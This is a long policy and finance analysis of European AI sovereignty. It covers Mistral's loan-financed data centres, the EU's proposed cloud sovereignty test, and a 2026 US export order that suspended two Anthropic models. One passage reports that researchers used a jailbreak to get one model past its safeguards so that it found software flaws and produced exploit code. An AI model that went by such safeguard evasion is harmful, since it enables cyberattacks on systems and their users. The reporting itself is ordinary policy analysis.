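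It also exposes Mistral to competition from China, whose companies publish strong open-weight models that anyone can adapt and self-host. At least one customer has left Mistral for one of these models. A buyer that chose Mistral because it is European would be unlikely to do that, but one that only wanted a good model on its own machines might switch readily.

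## March to May 2026: debt and a plan for 200 megawatts

Debt is risky for a company whose customers can easily switch, because it owes the same repayments even if they leave. On 30 March 2026 Mistral announced its first loan, of $830 million (€722 million), to put 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs into a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The loan equalled about two years' revenue at February's rate. The data centre was the first large site in a programme, and Borlänge was the second. Mistral wanted the programme to reach a total of 200 MW by the end of 2027.

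### Who lent and on what security

Seven banks lent the money: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and Japan's MUFG. Bpifrance and BNP Paribas own shares in Mistral, and BNP Paribas and HSBC are customers. These three banks could judge the business better than most lenders, but their willingness to lend is weaker evidence that a disinterested bank would have lent too.

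Mistral did not disclose the terms, according to Laurent (2026) in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. The banks' law firm, Linklaters, calls the deal the first "limited recourse" financing of GPUs in Europe. In such a loan, lenders expect repayment mainly from one project, here the GPUs and what customers pay to use them. If the project fails, lenders can normally seize its assets but have only limited claims on the borrower's other assets.

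GPUs are poor security by themselves because they lose value quickly. If Mistral repaid the €722 million in equal instalments over five years at 8 per cent interest, it would pay €181 million a year and still owe about €466 million after two years. If the whole loan had gone on chips and the chips had lost 60 per cent of their value by then, the banks could sell them for only €289 million. The banks therefore had to believe that the site would have paying users.

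Nvidia may be one of those users. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, writes that the site's computing capacity "will notably be made available to Nvidia". It does not say how much, for how long or at what price. If Nvidia is paying, it is helping Mistral to afford the chips that Nvidia sold it. Banks would welcome such a reliable customer, but part of a data centre promoted as a step towards European autonomy would then serve an American company.

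### Why borrow for chips that lose value

Mistral could have sold shares instead. At the €11.7 billion valuation of the ASML round, raising €722 million would have meant selling about 6 per cent of the company. By September 2026, when investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, that stake would have been worth around €1.2 billion. In the example above, interest comes to €182 million over five years. In hindsight, borrowing was much cheaper, but it would not have been if Mistral had stopped growing.

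Mistral could have rented computing capacity instead, but it could not count on finding enough. Lacroix told the company's conference in May that computing was becoming "supply constrained" and that Mistral wanted to secure capacity for itself and its customers, VentureBeat (2026) reported.

Mistral can cover the repayments if the chips stay busy. At €181 million a year, they come to about €1.50 per GPU-hour if the chips run around the clock, or €2.50 if they are in use 60 per cent of the time. Rent, electricity and staff are extra. Mensch's revenue forecast for Borlänge implied income of about €6.30 per GPU-hour, which would leave plenty for these other costs. But Borlänge is due to open in 2027 with a newer generation of chips, and customers will then expect to pay less for the old ones, while Mistral would still have about four years of repayments left. The repayments would also take half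 of its annual revenue at February's rate, so Mistral would struggle to make them if growth stalled.

### Whether Bruyères-le-Châtel is running

Mistral is also a tenant at this site, which the French company Eclairion owns and runs. The site consists of large steel platforms that hold computers in containers. Mistral's first cluster was to fill 66 containers of 600 kilowatts each, or about 40 MW, according to BeBeez's *Vive la révolution* (2025), a reprinted feature from the trade magazine DCD. The French government had approached data centre companies in 2024 to keep Mistral's computing in France. Eclairion's head of development said that "no one else in France could find 40MW in 2025."

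Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, promised to deliver the 18,000 GPUs in 2025, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025). It has apparently since withdrawn. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack left both the Mistral project and a planned 1 GW data centre at Bosquel in northern France. It had found larger projects in America, including a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic. The accounts of its withdrawal all rely on Bloomberg, but they are consistent with the fact that Mistral did not mention its industrial partners when it announced the loan twelve days later.

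The project continued despite the withdrawal, perhaps because another company was already involved. BeBeez had named the French cloud provider Scaleway as the hardware supplier. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* described a 40 MW cluster hosted by Scaleway at Eclairion's site as running.

The opening slipped by about half a year. The original plan was for summer 2025, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). According to the timeline on Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first racks arrived in July 2025, the machines were handling live work in February 2026 and the first outside customers joined in March. In June Nvidia confirmed that Mistral's first deployment, with 18,000 of its GB200 chips, was operating.

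It is less clear how many of the 13,800 newer chips are running. Some GB300s arrived in December 2025, before the loan, and on 28 May the storage software company VAST Data (2026) described Mistral's GB300 deployment as one of the largest in Europe. Mistral planned to start up the hardware bought with the loan by the end of June, but that month Nvidia still described the 44 MW data centre as under construction.

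The 44 MW probably includes the original 40 MW. Linklaters says the loan brings Mistral's capacity "to 44 MW", and Eclairion did not expect its next 60 MW of power until 2027. However, The Next Web lists the 40 MW and 44 MW separately, which would make 84 MW.

It also roughly fits the number of chips. Nvidia sells both types in racks of 72. At 100 kilowatts per rack, the minimum Mistral gave for the most advanced models, the 18,000 older chips would need 25 MW and the 13,800 newer ones 19 MW. Real racks may well draw more, so the fit would be tight. Bruyères-le-Châtel would then have about 720 GPUs per megawatt, compared with the 314 used to estimate 7,200 chips for Borlänge. But newer racks use more power. If a rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips drew 200 kilowatts, Borlänge could hold about 8,300, so the earlier estimate is still reasonable.

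### Les Ulis and Digital Realty

On 28 May Mistral announced a 10 MW data centre at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, to open between July and September. It will run only inference. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) says the site will reduce supply risks by giving the company "direct control over capacity".

The cluster that Digital Realty is to host, announced two weeks later, is probably the same project. Režić does not mention Les Ulis in reporting it, but the two match in size, area and timing. If so, counting both would overstate Mistral's capacity, and Mistral's "direct control" covers the computers but not the building.

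The table below counts them once. The split between the two sets of chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel is the estimate above.

| Site or target | Power | Position | Date running or due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, first chips | About 25 MW | Operating | February 2026 |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, chips bought with the loan | About 19 MW | Financed in March 2026 | Due by end of June 2026 |
| Les Ulis, probably with Digital Realty | 10 MW | Announced in May 2026 | Due July to September 2026 |
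| Borlänge | 23 MW | Leased, under construction | Due 2027 |
| **Total announced by May 2026** | **77 MW** | | |
| Still to find for the first target | 123 MW | Planned | End of 2027 |
| Still to find for the second target | 800 MW | Planned | 2030 |

### From 77 MW to a gigawatt

To meet its first target, Mistral needed another 123 MW running within 19 months, more than five times its share of Borlänge. Few of the obvious sites would be ready in time. EcoDataCenter's third building at Borlänge will not be finished until 2028. Eclairion's extra 60 MW should be available by 2027, but other customers were already queuing for it.

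Mistral, Nvidia and their partners are planning a much larger AI campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris. The French grid operator RTE (2026) has agreed to supply it with 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, with room to grow to 1,400 MW. If the first connection comes only at the deadline, it will be too late to help Mistral meet its 200 MW target. Mistral is also only a minor partner, according to Mensch, so most of that power may go to other companies.

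Mensch told French MPs in May that Mistral wanted a gigawatt by 2029, but the company gave the date as 2030 the same month. In August Mistral promised "up to 1 GW" by 2030, a promise it could meet with much less.

Mistral put the cost of its programme in France and Sweden at €4 billion. If that were meant to pay for 200 MW, it would come to €20 million per megawatt. Borlänge costs €52 million per megawatt, and the loan for Bruyères-le-Châtel comes to €16 million per megawatt. The Next Web cites Mensch's estimate of about $50 billion for a gigawatt, or €43 million per megawatt.

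The loan looks cheap because it paid for fewer than half of the GPUs at the site. If those chips use 19 MW, the loan comes to about €38 million per megawatt. It also excludes most of the cost of the site, which Eclairion financed separately. The investment firm Tikehau Capital had put €160 million into Eclairion by early 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics. Spread over the site's planned 60 MW at the time, that adds nearly €3 million per megawatt. Borlänge costs even more per megawatt, probably because its €1.2 billion includes newer chips and several years' rent.

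None of this explains how €4 billion could buy 200 MW. At Borlänge's price it would buy 77 MW, the same capacity Mistral had announced by the end of May. That may be a coincidence, but €4 billion seems much more likely to be the price of those sites than of the full 200 MW. At Mensch's price, the remaining 123 MW would cost over €5 billion more, and a full gigawatt would cost sixty times the March loan. Mistral could not borrow that much against its revenue, and over the summer it turned to Microsoft and to customers willing to commit in advance.

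### What this much power can do

American companies build much larger data centres than Mistral. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company and was the largest AI data centre in operation, had 946 MW of power for its computers. Mistral hopes to have about as much across all its sites in 2030. American companies should have more by then. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* mentions plans for a 5 GW cluster at Meta and 10 GW of infrastructure for OpenAI.

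The gap matters most for training. With similar chips, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take almost two years at Bruyères-le-Châtel and nearly three and a half years at Borlänge. With 200 MW it would take about five months, but only if all the chips were in one place. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, which is much harder between Sweden and Paris than between neighbouring racks.

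Mistral's new computing capacity is still much greater than what it had before. It trained Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, according to Nvidia's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. If a GB300 is twice as fast as an H200, the 13,800 GB300s that the loan financed could compute about nine times as fast as those 3,000 H200s. That is enough to train much better models than Mistral's last generation, but not to match a competitor that can use all of Colossus 2.

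Serving customers is easier to spread across sites, because each request needs only a few chips. At Mensch's figure of about one kilowatt for a permanent AI assistant, Borlänge could support 23,000 assistants, Bruyères-le-Châtel could support 44,000, and the full 200 MW could support 200,000. That total would be plenty for several large companies but would cover less than 1 per cent of French workers. Most people use AI far less than a permanent assistant would, so Mistral could serve many more of them with the same machines.

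### Opposition to data centres

With more sites, Mistral will also have more neighbours. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in May that resistance to data centres was growing in some communities and that unease about AI was spreading, especially among young people. RTÉ did not link the resistance to a particular Mistral site. Mensch told reporters that "some expected anguish" was natural because AI was changing how people work, but that "we'll be fine".

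This answers people who fear for their jobs, but not those who object to a data centre taking up the town's last industrial land, as the council leader in Borlänge did, or using power that a factory might want. Mistral can leave much of that argument to its landlords, who apply for the permits and deal with the councils. Eclairion told DCD that it had won local support by building lasting relationships with politicians.

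In 2025 the French government backed a bill that would let it treat data centres as projects of major national interest and overrule local authorities. It hoped to cut planning approval from 18 months to nine, according to BeBeez. That would make Mistral's 2027 target more realistic, but overruling local authorities is unlikely to reduce residents' existing resentment of a data centre.

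## 3 June 2026: the EU proposes a legal test for sovereign cloud

Like France, the European Commission is trying to speed up permits. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would apply directly in every EU country. Each country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where authorities would decide on a complete application within 12 months. CADA would also create the first EU-wide legal test of whether a cloud service is sovereign, and public bodies would have to use it when buying cloud services.

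### Too few data centres and a shrinking European share

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) begins by describing two problems, the EU's shortage of data-centre capacity and its dependence on a few foreign companies for cloud services. EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three hyperscalers from outside the EU hold over 70 per cent.

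European providers' market share roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, but the market was growing quickly, so their sales may still have risen. They would have if the market more than doubled. Their American competitors grew much faster and could spend more on new services.

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which would require growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. It also wants to meet the EU's full needs by 2035. In March, its vice-president for technology, Virkkunen (2026), gave an earlier date for tripling, 2030, in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*.

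More data centres would not necessarily make Europe less dependent, since American companies could build in the acceleration zones too. Lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Global Tech, think the faster permits could save companies a lot of time and money. If hyperscalers built most of the new capacity, the European share of the market could fall further. To prevent this, the Commission is relying on the sovereignty test to direct public money towards services that foreign governments cannot reach.

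### The four levels

The test has four levels, and each level includes all the criteria of the levels below it. The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). "Foreign" means from outside the EU.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | EU-based company; foreign owner allowed | Foreign owner allowed if it cannot read data or disrupt the service | No foreign control, except from approved countries | No foreign control |
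| Machines and customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU; buyer can make exceptions for data | As level 2 | In the EU; no exceptions for sensitive data |
| Staff | May be abroad, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Software | No detailed rules | Full list of components, checks on foreign code and a plan to replace it | As level 2 | No foreign control over any component |
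| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| Assessment | By the provider | By an independent auditor, reviewed yearly | As level 2 | As level 2 |

Level 1 is mostly about location. An American company could meet it through an EU subsidiary with a data centre in Sweden. The main restriction on foreign owners is that the provider must guarantee that its owner's country has no law requiring it to report security flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. This seems to be aimed at China, which has such a law.

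At level 2 a foreign company may own the provider, but the provider has to show that neither its owner nor a foreign government can read customer data or interrupt the service. It must also show that its owner cannot make it apply foreign sanctions that have no basis in European law. If Microsoft had sold the International Criminal Court a level 2 service, it would have had to prove in advance that the prosecutor could not lose his email account because of US sanctions.

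Level 3 excludes providers under foreign control. CADA takes its definition of control from the EU's defence funding rules, where it means the ability to decisively influence a company. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces the approach to national schemes, notably France's SecNumCloud. Unlike SecNumCloud, CADA does not cap foreign shareholdings. Auditors would examine every owner with at least 5 per cent, and any vetoes, loans or long supply contracts that might give an outsider as much power as shares would.

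Level 4 applies the same idea to software. The provider must show that no foreign company or state has effective control over how a component is developed or who fixes its flaws. Very few cloud services could meet this requirement today, because American companies write so much of the software.

None of the levels covers hardware, so a data centre full of Nvidia chips could in principle reach level 4. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reports that the Commission made a separate proposal for a revised Chips Act on the same day, to make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border semiconductor projects. Mistral's April proposal for defining a "European-controlled" company also left out chips.

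AI models are also exempt. Access to an AI system over the internet counts as a cloud service, but the system and its model do not. As the text stands, a French company could probably offer the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from a French data centre and still reach level 3.

### Which public bodies would need which level

Every public body would need at least level 1. The higher levels are for work that helps to preserve "public order" in defence, policing, justice, border control, or sectors such as energy, health, transport and water. National governments would have a year from the law's entry into force to decide which of this work needs level 2, 3 or 4, and would reassess this at least every two years. The Commission could overrule a government that chose the wrong level, and it would require the highest level for the most critical work, including some in defence. It expects most public services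 will not need level 3 or 4.

A town library could therefore keep its catalogue with an American company at level 1, while a police force might have to move its case files to a level 3 service within 12 months. The force could look for a new supplier in a central register of approved services, which Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* also describes. Buyers could ignore the levels if the register had no adequate service, if a similar tender within the past year had failed, or if complying would cost too much.

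Private companies would not have to follow these rules at first. The Commission could later require companies in critical sectors to assess and reduce their own risks. It also expects regulated industries to copy public buyers voluntarily. This matters to Mistral because it gets only about a fifth of its revenue from the public sector.

### How a foreign provider could reach level 3

The Commission could open level 3 to providers from a particular country if that country met six conditions:

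- The EU has formally recognised its protection of personal data as adequate.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on government access to other data.
- It cannot force the provider to disrupt a service or apply sanctions that European law does not support.
- It does not obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to European cloud services.
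- It gives European providers equal access to its public contracts.

The United States would probably fail the test. It has a partial data-protection decision, covering companies that join a special scheme, but its CLOUD Act, sanctions and export controls conflict with the next three conditions. Japan, Switzerland and Britain look like better candidates, and the Commission discussed its plans with them beforehand.

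### Which level Borlänge could reach

Mistral's planned service at Borlänge would easily meet the rules on where machines are located, and its Swedish landlord should cause no difficulty. The French authorities would decide whether to recognise the service, because Mistral has its head office in France.

The rules on data are harder to meet, even at level 1. They cover metadata, usage records and login details as well as the text a customer sends. Mistral's European inference option would fail level 1 on its present terms, because some of this data may leave the EU. Mistral could fix this by offering public bodies a stricter contract at Borlänge, which would be much easier than building a data centre.

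Level 2 would take more work. Mistral would have to make sure its Californian subsidiary had no access to European customers' data and could not order staff in Europe to disclose it. It would also need a cybersecurity certificate. The EU has not finished its own scheme for cloud services, so France's demanding SecNumCloud would probably apply instead.

Nvidia could be an obstacle at this level too, because its chips are exempt but the software that runs them is not. Auditors would have to check the source code of any part that affected security, and Nvidia would have to let them. Mistral would also need a tested plan for replacing the software if Nvidia failed or the US government restricted it. No obvious replacement would run Nvidia's chips equally well. The annexes accept a fallback with "minimal viable functionality", so Mistral might satisfy an auditor by showing that it could run a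 small model on ordinary processors. If auditors were stricter, Borlänge might not get past level 1.

For level 3, Mistral would also have to show that it was free of foreign control. It probably was in February, judging by its main shareholders. But an auditor would need to read its agreements with investors, which could give an American fund a veto over important decisions. The auditor would also need to look closely at Nvidia, which is both a shareholder and Mistral's main supplier, because under the annexes long supply contracts combined with ownership links can be a source of control. Mistral depends heavily on Nvidia, but there is no sign that Nvidia directs its decisions.

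Everyone running a level 3 service must be an EU citizen, so a British or Moroccan engineer in Paris could not work on it. Mistral would also have to replace its American subcontractor Cloudflare or exclude it from this service. Mistral has not said who will staff the service at Borlänge or which subcontractors it will use there.

Borlänge could probably reach level 3 if Mistral designed a service for it and Nvidia cooperated with the auditors. It cannot reach level 4 while Nvidia controls the software for its chips. The February announcement promised European data storage and a European operator, which are not enough to establish any level.

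Even level 3 would not put Mistral's customers entirely beyond the reach of American courts. A European-controlled provider must isolate its foreign subsidiaries, but the criteria do not cover US jurisdiction over the parent company itself, and Mistral may be subject to it. In this respect the Commission's test is weaker than the one Herblin-Stoop of Mistral gave French MPs, which ruled out any American jurisdiction over stored data.

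### How an American "sovereign cloud" compares

The hyperscalers also sell sovereign services in Europe. Amazon, for instance, has built a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, which its German subsidiaries run. Such a service should meet level 1 easily, and might do so before Mistral.

Level 2 is much less certain. The American company would argue that it had separated the subsidiary too thoroughly to retrieve customers' data, even under a court order. But a US court applying the CLOUD Act might decide that a parent controls whatever its wholly owned subsidiary holds. A level 2 provider must prove roughly what Carniaux of Microsoft France told the French Senate he could not guarantee.

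The Commission wrote that hyperscalers' tailored services fail to deal with foreign laws or the risk of disruption. But it left level 2 open to foreign-owned companies, so auditors would have to judge whether any of them had solved these problems. A lenient auditor could approve an American service for hospitals and power companies at the same level as a European one.

American companies could do better by licensing their software to a European operator. Two French companies, Orange and Capgemini, own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in France. Level 3 permits foreign software if auditors can check it, and the annexes accept joint ventures between European and foreign companies, so Bleu might reach the same level as Mistral at Borlänge. A US export ban could stop Microsoft from updating Bleu's software, just as it could stop Nvidia from updating Mistral's.

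### Too protectionist or too weak

American technology companies attacked CADA on the day it appeared. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) made their case on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google. The charge of discrimination is accurate for levels 3 and 4, which a company can fail purely because of who controls it. *Cloud and AI development act* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, found that the critics who call the proposal discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU, while several groups in the EU support it.

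In its defence, the Commission argues that world trade rules allow governments to restrict public purchasing when public order requires it. This is probably why the phrase "public order" appears so often in CADA. Foreign companies could also keep selling to most public bodies at the lower levels.

CADA also contains a more ordinary preference for European products. Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would have to give some credit for European technology, including chips. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. That could decide a close contest, but a European bid with all 15 points would still lose to an American bid that scored 16 points more on everything else.

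Public buyers may worry more about paying extra for a worse service. Cost was one reason a French Senate committee narrowed a similar national bill. Covington's lawyers expect some authorities to delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need. They also note that two countries could choose different levels for the same kind of work. The exceptions for high costs and missing alternatives should protect buyers from the worst outcomes, but each use would probably give an American company another contract.

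Other critics think CADA would change too little. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, concludes that CADA is "more likely to preserve the status quo" than to help a European alternative grow (Irion, 2026). One of its main complaints is about the public order threshold. The threshold is a serious weakness because any public body below it needs only level 1, which American companies can meet. European cloud companies could also reasonably call the treatment of joint ventures a loophole, since Microsoft would still earn licence fees from a level 3 service.

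European providers have such a small share of the market that they could not quickly take over the hyperscalers' work under a stricter law. If every school and town hall needed level 3, many would find no supplier and would have to use the exceptions. The Commission's gradual approach is sensible if governments assign the higher levels to many systems, but European providers will gain very little if only a few defence and intelligence systems are included.

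CADA is also evidence for the two AI Now Institute researchers' complaint that the EU wrongly treats cloud and AI as separate markets. CADA's title mentions both, but its sovereignty test doesn't cover the AI model. A ministry could rent a level 3 service running a closed American model and lose the model if the US government ordered its maker to end the licence. A model with open weights would avoid this risk, but Mistral gets no credit under the test for offering one.

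Under CADA, frontier AI projects involving at least three member states could also receive public computing time. The EU would at least match what those states contributed, if it had enough capacity. This might eventually produce more European models. In the meantime, a ministry would have to find out for itself whether a foreign government could cut off its access to the model it was buying.

### Parliament and Council in late 2026

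CADA was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when the European Parliament's research service listed it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that MEPs wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies compete worldwide. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, decide on the proposal as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

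The Council and Parliament both support the general idea. The Council had called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in December 2025, and Parliament had voted for technological sovereignty by a large majority in January 2026. They may find it harder to agree on how strict the criteria should be, and Covington's lawyers expect the four levels to be one of the main points of conflict.

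Even a quick agreement would come too late for the Borlänge data centre's opening in 2027. If the law entered into force at the end of that year, governments would have until the end of 2028 to assign levels, and public bodies might take another year to change suppliers. Mistral will have to choose the site's staff and subcontractors before it knows how many customers will need level 3.

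## 12 June 2026: a US order takes two leading models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the best AI models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, so European users lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. It came nine days after the Commission proposed CADA, whose sovereignty test does not cover AI models.

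Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in software.

### The order and Anthropic's objection

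The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time (11:21 pm in Paris), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's non-American employees, as Fortune (2026) also reported. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. A laboratory that knows its staff can follow such a rule. A public website can't easily do so, because even if it blocks internet addresses in France, an address in Texas doesn't reveal the user's nationality.

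The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Americans therefore lost access to the models too.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then alerted senior US officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

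Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that almost nobody could release a new model if the government held every company to this standard. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

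Anthropic's later tests support its case. In the most serious example in Amazon's report, Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the reach of the US order. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It had also left the exploit code out of its first statement, so the government had somewhat more reason for concern than that statement suggested. Even so, a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so it is hard to see why nationality should have decided who could use the model.

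*Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, offers another explanation. It places the order in the US campaign to hold back Chinese AI and says one aim was to prevent distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This would explain the order's focus on foreigners. However, the Council cites no evidence that US officials had this aim, and the officials could have restricted Chinese users without cutting off the French.

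### How access returned

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the clearance, while Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Constantin (2026), *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, which is slightly longer than the "two-week" standoff in the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

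Some customers may have waited longer. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore Fable 5 at Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". On 30 June it was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. The next day it announced that access to both models was back, but did not say whether that included every partner abroad.

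Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models so that officials could test them before release. This may make another sudden shutdown less likely, because officials could raise concerns before customers came to rely on a model. But it also gives the US government a bigger role in the release of models that Europeans depend on. Anthropic offered European governments nothing comparable in the same announcement.

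*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. European companies could therefore face similar limits whichever leading American laboratory they chose.

### What European users lost

Losing Fable 5 probably did less damage because the model was only three days old. Few companies will have moved important work to it, and most could return to the model they had used the week before.

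A shutdown a year later could have done much more harm. Suppose an insurer had built 40 automated tasks on Fable 5, such as sorting claims and drafting letters. Another model would respond differently to the same instructions, so staff would have to retest each task. If each test took one person two working days, a team of five would need 16 working days, or just over three weeks, and would finish after the 18-day order had ended.

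Losing Mythos 5 may have mattered more. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that run power and water systems, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The organisations used it to find weaknesses in their own computers before attackers did. A foreign water company that relied on Mythos 5 for this work had to stop the work for at least 18 days, while some US organisations regained access after 14.

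### Brussels, Evian and VivaTech

The European Commission objected on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said measures against the risks of advanced AI "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Regnier also said the Commission was looking closely at the practical consequences for European users.

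The next day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models. She also said the order showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Europe can reasonably seek both access to American models and independence from them, because European alternatives will take years to build. The Commission also had little to bargain with. According to the Reuters report, the EU was still seeking access to Mythos to study its effects.

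G7 leaders began their summit at Evian in the French Alps that evening. Over dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners might be countries or companies. The scheme would have restored access sooner, but the US government would still have decided whom to trust. A country could have lost its trusted status in an unrelated dispute, such as the one over Greenland in January.

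President Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist", in Brasil 247's Portuguese translation (*Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*, 2026). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on his way to the summit that countries needed to "build out and diversify" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

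The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and smaller companies, including Mistral, joined the leaders for lunch on 17 June. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced no binding agreement. An alliance might have given Europeans some warning of the next order, but many of them had just come to distrust American leadership.

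VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, opened the same day. AFP's *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (2026) reported that the order had already pushed dependence on foreign technology to the top of the fair's agenda. France and Germany used the fair to call for European AI sovereignty, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026). Politicians who agree on little else did the same, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

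They offered fewer ideas about how to achieve it. The Decoder found that European experts agreed the order was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next. It also found that Europe was short of large data centres and the electricity to run them. The French Council wanted governments to create demand by favouring European suppliers in public contracts. It also suggested recruiting the foreign engineers who work for American AI companies, since the order had shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of its best models.

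### Companies spread their risk

Large companies at VivaTech were calmer than the politicians. Marchandon reports in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data analytics company ChapsVision were already using a mix of American, Chinese and European models. None told Reuters that the shutdown had stopped any of its work.

Siemens uses several models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron. Cedrik Neike, who runs its industrial software and automation business, warned against confusing sovereignty with producing everything at home. Renault works with Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and has only begun to try DeepSeek. ChapsVision, which has won French and German government contracts to replace the US company Palantir, uses Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Mistral and Qwen. For ChapsVision, sovereignty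 means having a credible replacement ready if a supplier cuts off an important service.

A second supplier is much less useful if the same government can stop both. Suppose a company has two suppliers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the company would lose both in the same year on average once in 400 years. If a single US order would cut off both, the chance of losing both is close to 5 per cent, or once in 20 years. The request to OpenAI suggests that the risks are not independent.

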